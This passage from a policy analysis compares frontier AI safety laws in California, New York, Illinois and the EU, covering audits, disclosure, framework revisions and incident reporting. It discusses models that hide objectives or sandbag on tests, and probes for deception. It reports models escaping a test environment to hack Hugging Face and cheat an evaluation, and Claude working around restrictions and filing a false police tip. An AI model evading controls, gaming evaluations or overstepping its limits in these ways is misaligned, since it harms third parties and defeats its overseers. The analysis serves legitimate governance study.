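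These differences matter less for companies that sell worldwide, because the EU's broader list applies to them anyway. For those companies, the main gap is in method, since two developers can assess the risk of biological weapons in very different ways.

### What lawmakers removed

California's legislature passed a bill with much stronger testing duties, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It would have required safety testing and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other provisions that did not return in 2025. Before starting to train a covered model, developers would have had to put in place a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. Independent auditors would have checked developers every year.

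Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. A developer cannot switch off copies of an open model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Newsom said in his veto message that regulation should be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning that the state needed better evidence of where the technology was heading before it settled on rules.

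Lawmakers weakened SB 53 by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They removed it while amending the bill to answer its opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

New York's legislature kept a restriction on release for longer. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If another person caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Developers also had to record the tests they relied on and their results. The prohibition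 depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, whereas strict liability, the term Gluck uses for it, normally means liability without fault.

The argument for the bar is that test results could have blocked a release. Under the amended law, a developer whose tests reveal a serious danger can publish that finding and still release the model if its framework allows this. The developer might face lawsuits later, but the RAISE Act wouldn't stop the release. A bar would also have applied to the developer most willing to take risks, the one its competitors in a race worry about.

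The argument against this clause is that there is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk for a frontier model, so a developer might learn that it had broken the law only when a court disagreed with its judgment. Hochul complained that the bill's obligations in general lacked "adequate specificity", and that criticism fits this clause well. The vagueness can also put cautious companies at an unfair disadvantage, since they may hold back a model that a bolder competitor would release under the same wording.

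Courts apply standards of reasonableness to new technologies, and those standards become clearer as cases accumulate and professional practice settles, but this happens slowly compared with the pace of model releases. The bar would probably have had little effect on ordinary releases, where experts could argue either way. It would have mattered most when a developer's own tests showed a grave danger and commercial pressure pushed it to launch anyway. Such cases may be rare, but preventing them is a large part of why these laws exist.

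### Laws about auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, one part of what California dropped. According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The developer must provide the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require auditors to read them on its premises or sign confidentiality agreements.

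The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. It must explain any material deviations, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

This addresses a weakness in laws that rely on frameworks, under which outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer ran the tests it promised. In the earlier example, an auditor would discover that the first developer had skipped its four-week evaluation. The finding might also help California's Attorney General, since companies are likely to use the same framework in both states. At the second developer, the auditor might find nothing wrong, because the audit checks procedure, not whether the models are safe. Audits could give companies another reason to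 keep their promises vague.

California passed two laws on auditors in 2026. SB 813 sets up certification for "independent verification organizations", which can review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence and reporting, starting in 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California, Connecticut and Virginia as states that have enacted laws on independent verification.

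Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, but SB 813 offers a modest incentive. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, as Moses notes. Some developers may find that worth paying for. A competitor that prefers to save the time can legally skip the audit, so SB 813 does not create a floor. It may still increase the supply of qualified evaluators, which any later testing requirement would need. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53's approach but also see a shortage of evaluators, and write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

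### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September 2026. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order cited apparent attempts to create biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It set 2027 deadlines for state agencies to carry out the two auditor laws. It also asked for recommendations on independent verification of developers' frameworks and risk assessments, on placing verifiers inside laboratories, and on a "kill switch" whose effectiveness verifiers would keep checking.

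After consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, California's Government Operations Agency recommended changes that would reverse the central choice in SB 53. The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

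None of this is law. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another executive order the following week. The order would let agencies begin administrative work before the legislature acts, but it would not enact the bills. Newsom hoped for a special session so that new laws could take effect sooner, but Wolffe thought the decision to call one would more likely fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law.

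If the state set a baseline, California would come much closer to a uniform floor than it does under SB 53, because developers could no longer choose how demanding their obligations are. Lawmakers would still have to decide which tests to require and what result is good enough. How hard that is depends partly on politics and partly on how much anyone can learn from testing a model.

### What tests can show

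Most current safety tests are behavioral, meaning that evaluators give a model questions or tasks and study what it does. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws rely on such tests for conclusions the tests cannot support. Its main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Suppose one model is harmless and another behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If the second hides its objective successfully, both produce the same test record, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. The concern has some empirical support, since the paper cites research in which models distinguished tests from real use.

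Seth and Sankarapu compare the access needed to check each law's safety claims with the access that independent evaluators usually have. They rate Article 55 as partly verifiable if evaluators get structured access to models. They give SB 53 their worst rating because they think its claims about catastrophic risk require access that outside verifiers do not currently have. They think California kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of checking them.

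Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's activations. In one set of results they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The researchers who ran those tests knew which responses were deceptive and had access to the model's internals. An evaluator looking for an unknown objective would have a harder job. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for interpreting models' internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

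The best reply starts from another of their concessions, that behavioral tests are enough to show that a model has a capability. Much of the work on catastrophic risk is about whether a model has a particular capability. If testers get a model to give a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, that is enough reason to require safeguards, whatever the model's objectives are. Failing to find the capability is weaker evidence, since the model may be underperforming on purpose or the testers may not have tried hard enough. Good elicitation reduces both problems but doesn't eliminate them.

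The laws also do not require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks, the Code requires them to justify the risk that remains, and SB 53 requires them to describe their approach. A developer can comply while admitting that it cannot rule out hidden objectives, and can respond with security measures and close monitoring. Seth and Sankarapu largely anticipate this point, because they separate what satisfies a law from what an independent party can verify. The Code already lists activations among the things evaluators may need, so it leaves room for the kind of evidence Seth and Sankarapu want.

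The reply is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, where the risk depends mostly on what the model can do. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Code and all three state laws also cover, because a good test result may be better evidence of how the model behaves when tested than of how it will behave afterwards. If California does set baseline standards, capability tests are the easier place to start, because evaluators can define a threshold and repeat the test on every developer's models. A pass mark for loss of control would be harder to justify on behavioral evidence alone, and it could delay every developer by the same month and still let a dangerous model through.

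## What developers must disclose and what their documents show

The laws leave most choices about testing to developers, so outsiders have to rely on company documents to learn what each developer has promised and what its tests found. A developer willing to spend a month on testing also needs some reason to believe that its competitors are doing the same, and it can get that only from what they publish or from a regulator that reads what they file.

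In California and New York, developers publish their safety framework and a report on each new model, but send summaries of the risks from internal use only to officials. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a more detailed framework and much more detailed model reports, but these go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary or nothing at all.

### The safety framework

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's disclosure duties, lists the ten topics that a framework must address. Besides thresholds, mitigations, deployment reviews and outside testers, the developer has to describe how it:

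- builds national, international and industry standards into the framework
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models
- revises the framework, and decides when a changed model needs a new report

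The developer must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, where rivals and journalists can read it as well as the Attorney General. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material modification, publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not define "material". It also appears to let a developer adopt a change up to 30 days before publishing it, and release a model in that time under terms that nobody outside the company has seen.

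New York imposes the same duties, except that it requires developers to describe each topic "in detail". Under the New York State Senate's amended text, the state's new AI office may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly.

The Code requires some things that the state laws do not. According to Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached, and explain whether governments or other outside parties influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. Competitors would find the forecast very useful, so a company will probably write it more candidly for a regulator than for its own website.

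A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and every later update, within five business days of confirming it. But METR reports that a signatory must publish a summary only if and to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if something, such as a serious incident, casts doubt on them. The assessment must cover any times the company failed to follow its framework, and why. Under the state laws, developers must review their frameworks yearly but do not have to look for their own breaches.

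### The report on each new model

Under the state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put this in a system card, the long document that many developers already publish with a new model.

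The statutes require only summaries, so a developer could probably comply with a few paragraphs on each risk. It might report that its staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, that one outside group took part, and that the model stayed below the company's threshold, without disclosing how hard the testers had tried.

The AI Office gets far more information. A signatory's model report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The signatory must explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance where a comparison exists. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An official can therefore read, for example, how the model answered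 a question about a pathogen, and may notice that it refused immediately and that the testers did not try again.

The report must also explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Signatories attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. They describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

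Signatories normally give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market. They can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report without delay. A signatory can therefore launch a model before submitting the full report, but it must finish the risk assessment first.

The state laws set no schedule for updating a model report. A developer must issue a new one when it substantially modifies the model, and its own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same improvement to a model and disagree about whether it requires a new report.

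The Code requires a signatory to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been materially undermined, for example because the model has gained new tools. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

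### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The statute sets no requirements for their content or length.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the internal-use summaries from the public. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES's yearly report covers critical safety incidents, so the summaries may not appear there, even in anonymous form. The act expressly lets officials share incident reports and certain employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that clause does not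 cover the summaries.

New York gives its officials somewhat more control. A developer needs the AI office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The public cannot see the summaries in New York either.

The Code has no equivalent series of reports on internal use. A model report must describe how the company has used and expects to use the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But a signatory must provide that report only for a model it places on the EU market.

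There are good reasons for confidentiality. A frank account of how a model might evade its developer's controls could help someone steal or misuse it, and a company would write less frankly if it expected the press to publish its words. But secrecy weakens the racing argument, because competitors cannot tell whether a laboratory manages the risks of its unreleased models with any care.

### Redaction and technical documentation

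The state laws let a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The trade secret exception probably matters most for comparing companies. A developer could argue that the exact score at which it would hold back a model is commercially sensitive, since a rival could infer from it how the company tests. If two developers both redact that score, readers cannot tell which has the stricter rule. The disclosure provisions do not require developers to file the unredacted version with the state, so officials would have to ask for it or obtain it in a lawsuit.

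Under the Code, a signatory can redact the model report it sends to the AI Office only if national security laws require it.

| Document | Who sees it | What the developer may redact | When it must be updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, state laws | The public | Trade secrets, security-related information and anything other laws protect | After a yearly review, as appropriate; 30 days to publish a material change |
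| Framework, EU Code | AI Office; a public summary only where necessary | Nothing, in the AI Office's copy | After an assessment at least every 12 months, as appropriate |
| Model report, state laws | The public | Same as for the framework | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Model report, EU Code | AI Office; a public summary only where necessary | Only what national security laws require, in the AI Office's copy | When the risk justification weakens; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
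| Internal-use summary, state laws | Cal OES, and New York's AI office from 2027 | The redaction rules cover only published documents | Every three months, or on another schedule |

The AI Act also requires documentation for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. The Code's transparency chapter provides a standard form for it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories give relevant information to companies that build products on the model, and to the AI Office on request. They keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* notes that the Code only encourages signatories to consider making this information public. But they must publish a summary of their training content, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page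 on Kris Yotam's wiki.

These documents are mainly about copyright and helping other companies use the model, so they show little about how much safety work a developer does. Coverage is also uneven. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety chapter, so xAI must meet the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

### How far the published frameworks differ

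California's legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law it passed gives developers a list of ten topics to address but no standard form or common scale of risk, so two frameworks can cover every topic and still be very hard to compare.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers shortly before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent.

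The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and frontier AI has had a few years. That doesn't explain the gap between 18 and 54 percent, because at least one developer had already documented each practice behind the higher figure.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the best practices combined would score 75 percent. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though neither practice requires new science. In risk analysis, where some of the methods may not exist yet, the best practices combined would score only 39 percent.

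All 12 scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several developers assessed risk relative to their competitors. If two companies each promise to keep risk acceptable, outsiders cannot tell whether they have promised the same thing. Because SB 53 holds each developer to its own wording, this is evidence against the premise that competitors all have the same duties.

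The study scored only whether a commitment appeared in a document, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, and the scoring required judgment. The state laws may also not cover some of the 12 companies, so the spread among covered companies could be narrower.

The scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues published them in December 2025, before SB 53 came into force. Zhu (2026) reports in *Silent Revision* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since issued new versions of their frameworks. OpenAI kept its main framework but added a second governance document in May 2026. Scores for the current versions might be higher or lower, and Zhu's study examines the direction of the changes.

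### Silent revisions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied the same 12 developers and asked how much of a revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own account. Zhu collected 43 framework files, including some that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected 9 related documents and every changelog, marked-up copy or announcement that came with a revision.

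Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced each commitment from the old text to the new one, producing 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a given result. Zhu did not count rewording that left a commitment equally strong.

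Zhu then put each material change into one of three groups. A change was announced if the developer's account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account identified the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

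strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. The other four were all revisions by xAI, which published no account, so they have no rate. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64 percent

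lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30 percent

Anyone who relied on the developers' accounts would therefore have missed three in ten of the changes completely. For about another third, they would have known roughly where to look but not what had changed.

OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped a commitment to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog covered the change. Google DeepMind partially announced a change to one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text gave twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example of the pace of progress it meant. The new text referred only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions.

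Developers also announced some large changes plainly. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Disclosing a change openly does not show that the change is small or that it makes the framework safer.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all 12 pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a section of non-binding recommendations. Only eight of the 230 were moves. The 230 also include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, which Zhu counted as weakened. Without those 54, the share is 70 percent.

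These figures leave out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes. That share describes the documents as a whole more fairly, although a new commitment on one subject does not make up for a lost one on another. The 75 percent figure better shows what happens to a commitment after a developer makes it.

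On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33 and 30 percent. So developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but they were more likely to mention a weakening vaguely than a strengthening. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Staff who write a changelog may simply describe the parts they worked on and are proud of.

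### Before and after SB 53

SB 53's duty to justify changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60 percent (92 of 153 changes) in the three pairs that developers completed before that date and 67 percent (160 of 239) in the five they completed afterwards. Across all 12 pairs, the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent.

Zhu makes no causal claim from these figures, and they would not support one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear both before and after the date, so the figures compare different sets of companies. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. The later group also leaves out four 2026 revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu treats those as having no silent changes, so including them would lower the later rate somewhat.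 At most, the figures show that the new duty has not produced an obvious improvement in its first months.

The study's other main weakness is the coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the changes first, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and uncertain entries. Other runs of Claude models served as checks, but no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied and accounts for more versions than any other.

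The strict rate held up fairly well when two further Claude models coded a sample of the changes. They got 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent from Zhu's codes. The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate also depends on the unit, and drops to 49 percent for a reader who wants to know only whether a section of the framework changed.

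Zhu does not compare these rates with those in other industries either, so it is unclear whether they are unusually high for documents that companies write about themselves.

### Justifying a change and listing it

Zhu's main legal argument does not depend on the exact percentages. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish a justification, and the Code requires a changelog that describes "how and why" the framework has changed. A developer can meet either requirement in general terms, without listing each commitment it altered.

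Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve. The changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That reason is quite possibly adequate under the law, but readers would not learn from it that the discussions might now be half as frequent. The change is also a small example of a legal minimum weakening a company's commitment, since SB 53 and the Code both set a yearly interval.

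Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would meet this requirement. In one Anthropic revision, the redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts that Anthropic published alongside it fully announced only three. But the redline did not make clear the direction of the other two, and in a longer revision a few important edits could be hard to find among hundreds of trivial ones.

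Anyone can use ordinary software to compare two versions of an American framework if somebody has saved the old text, which SB 53 does not require the developer to keep online. The AI Office receives every version from signatories and can make the comparison itself. However, software cannot determine which edits matter, and Zhu needed a long codebook and several rounds of review to do so. A required list of changes would give that work to the company, which knows what it changed. It would also give officials a specific claim to check, whereas a developer that leaves a change out of a general justification has probably not said anything false.

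Listing changes would help rivals and officials find out sooner and with less effort when a developer weakens its framework, though it would not stop the developer from doing so. New York may be the easiest place to try this, because the RAISE Act authorizes the state's AI office to write rules and to consider additional publication requirements. SB 53 has no similar clause, so California's legislature would probably have to amend the law.

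## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Frameworks and model reports cover a developer's plans and its findings before a release. All of these laws also require developers to report certain incidents to a public body. Depending on which events the laws cover, the incident reports could support a common floor by exposing companies whose precautions failed and by alerting officials to dangers that competitors' models probably share.

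### The definitions

California, New York and Illinois share a definition. In SB 53, as the California Legislature enacted it, a "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
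- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

The New York State Senate's text repeats these categories, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill filed in May. The enacted Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

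Every incident category except deception requires actual harm. If spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the company to report the theft, at least until someone used the copy to injure people.

The states' threshold for harm from a catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the actual harm must reach this threshold for the risk to have materialized. The more natural reading is that it must, though a lawyer could argue that smaller harm is enough if the event could easily have been much worse.

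The deception category covers near misses, but only those in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover a model that breaks out without deceiving its developer, or one that deceives only a customer or a government agency.

The EU's term is "serious incident". The AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it:

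- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report in the EU. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to a patient's death, for example, the developer would probably have to report it there. The three states would not require a report, because the developer had not lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

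### Deadlines and triggers

| Law or document | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (from 2027) | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
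| EU Code of Practice | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. However, this rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so someone must have suffered harm before the 24 hours can start, except in deception cases. A developer that loses control of a model and fears it is about to hurt people has no clear duty under these laws to warn anyone.

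The event that starts the clock can matter as much as the number of days allowed. Suppose engineers notice strange activity on Monday 1 March 2027. By noon on Wednesday 3 March they have good reason to believe that a model deceived its monitors in a way that meets the states' definition, and on Friday 12 March an internal inquiry confirms it. Illinois would require a report by noon on Saturday 6 March. SB 53 doesn't define "discovered", so California's deadline could be 18 March if the company discovered the incident when it formed that belief, or 27 March if it discovered the incident only when the inquiry confirmed it.

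New York would probably expect a report on the same day as Illinois would. Its law also refers to 72 hours from a "determination", which a company might read as permission to finish its inquiry first. That reading would leave the reasonable-belief trigger with little purpose. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline among the law's marked differences from California's.

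If the model had also caused a serious breach of another company's systems, a Code signatory that learned of it on 3 March would have until 8 March to tell the AI Office. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a copy of the Code's safety chapter, applies this deadline even if the signatory only suspects its model caused the breach, as long as the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The Act itself only requires reporting "without undue delay", so Meta, which has not signed the Code, has no deadline in days.

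### What the reports contain and who sees them

A report to California or New York need only give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Signatories to the Code must report much more. The initial report has to cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the signatory's response, as far as the signatory knows them. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, which may include data on near misses. The AI Office may hear of an incident later than New York's officials do, but it should eventually know far more about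 it.

Signatories also have to look for incidents. They must review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and they must tell users and companies that build on their models how to report problems. The state laws let each large developer decide in its framework how to look for incidents.

The public sees very little of this information because the three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, although officials can share the reports with other parts of government. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

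The first official count required by any of these laws will appear in Cal OES's first annual report, due from January 2027, which will give anonymized, aggregated information. The Illinois bill set 2029 for that state's first report. The Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports or totals. The laws cover so few developers that a detailed summary could reveal which company it describes, so California's officials may publish little beyond totals. A low total would be weak evidence that models are behaving safely, because the definition leaves out so much. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest example of what it leaves out.

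### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them the flagship Sol, left a secure test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. It calls the incident the first documented case of an autonomous AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

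Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI is a covered developer and its flagship is very likely a frontier model, so whether the event had to be reported depends on how the law defines a reportable incident.

**Theft or alteration of weights** must result in death or bodily injury to qualify, and neither appears to have occurred. Even if the models had obtained a frontier model's weights, that alone would not have met this requirement.

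The event matches two of the causes the law lists for catastrophic risk. The models carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But nothing suggests that the harm came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of the models for a time. Again, the law requires death or injury.

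**Deception** is the difficult category. The test environment was one of OpenAI's controls, and the models got around it. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive subversion, and a model that escapes to cheat on a test is presumably not doing what the test was designed to elicit. Two conditions remain: the conduct must be deceptive, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Breaking out of an environment is not necessarily deceptive, though cheating on an evaluation would give the developer a false result. An ability to attack a real company's systems without instructions plausibly demonstrates the increased risk, but one could reply that cheating on a test is a long way from a mass-casualty attack.

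California's conclusion is defensible, but a stricter official could have read the deception category the other way. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but their identical categories would probably have produced the same result, and the 72-hour deadline would not have mattered. New York's AI office can write rules, so it could clarify what counts as deception before a similar case arises.

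It is less clear whether European law requires a report. Of the four harms in the EU's AI Act, death or serious harm to health seems not to have occurred. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but its systems may not legally count as critical infrastructure, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption. A breach of fundamental rights obligations might depend on whether the models reached personal data about people in the EU. It is unclear whether the cost of a break-in amounts to "serious harm to property".

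The case for reporting is stronger under the Code. Its five-day deadline applies to a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly mentions cyberattacks, which fits this event. However, the Code also states that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording, so a breach may have to be reported only if it causes one of the Act's four harms, with the five-day rule setting the deadline. Alternatively, the breach itself may count as a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't settle this because, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, it covers only high-risk AI systems and not the separate duty on general-purpose models. A cautious signatory in OpenAI's position would have reported within five days.

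Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the event from a company blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that he also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, because incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and a member of Parliament might not know that one had arrived. The duty to report already applied at the time of the event, but the Commission only gained the power to punish breaches shortly afterwards.

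### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

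In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

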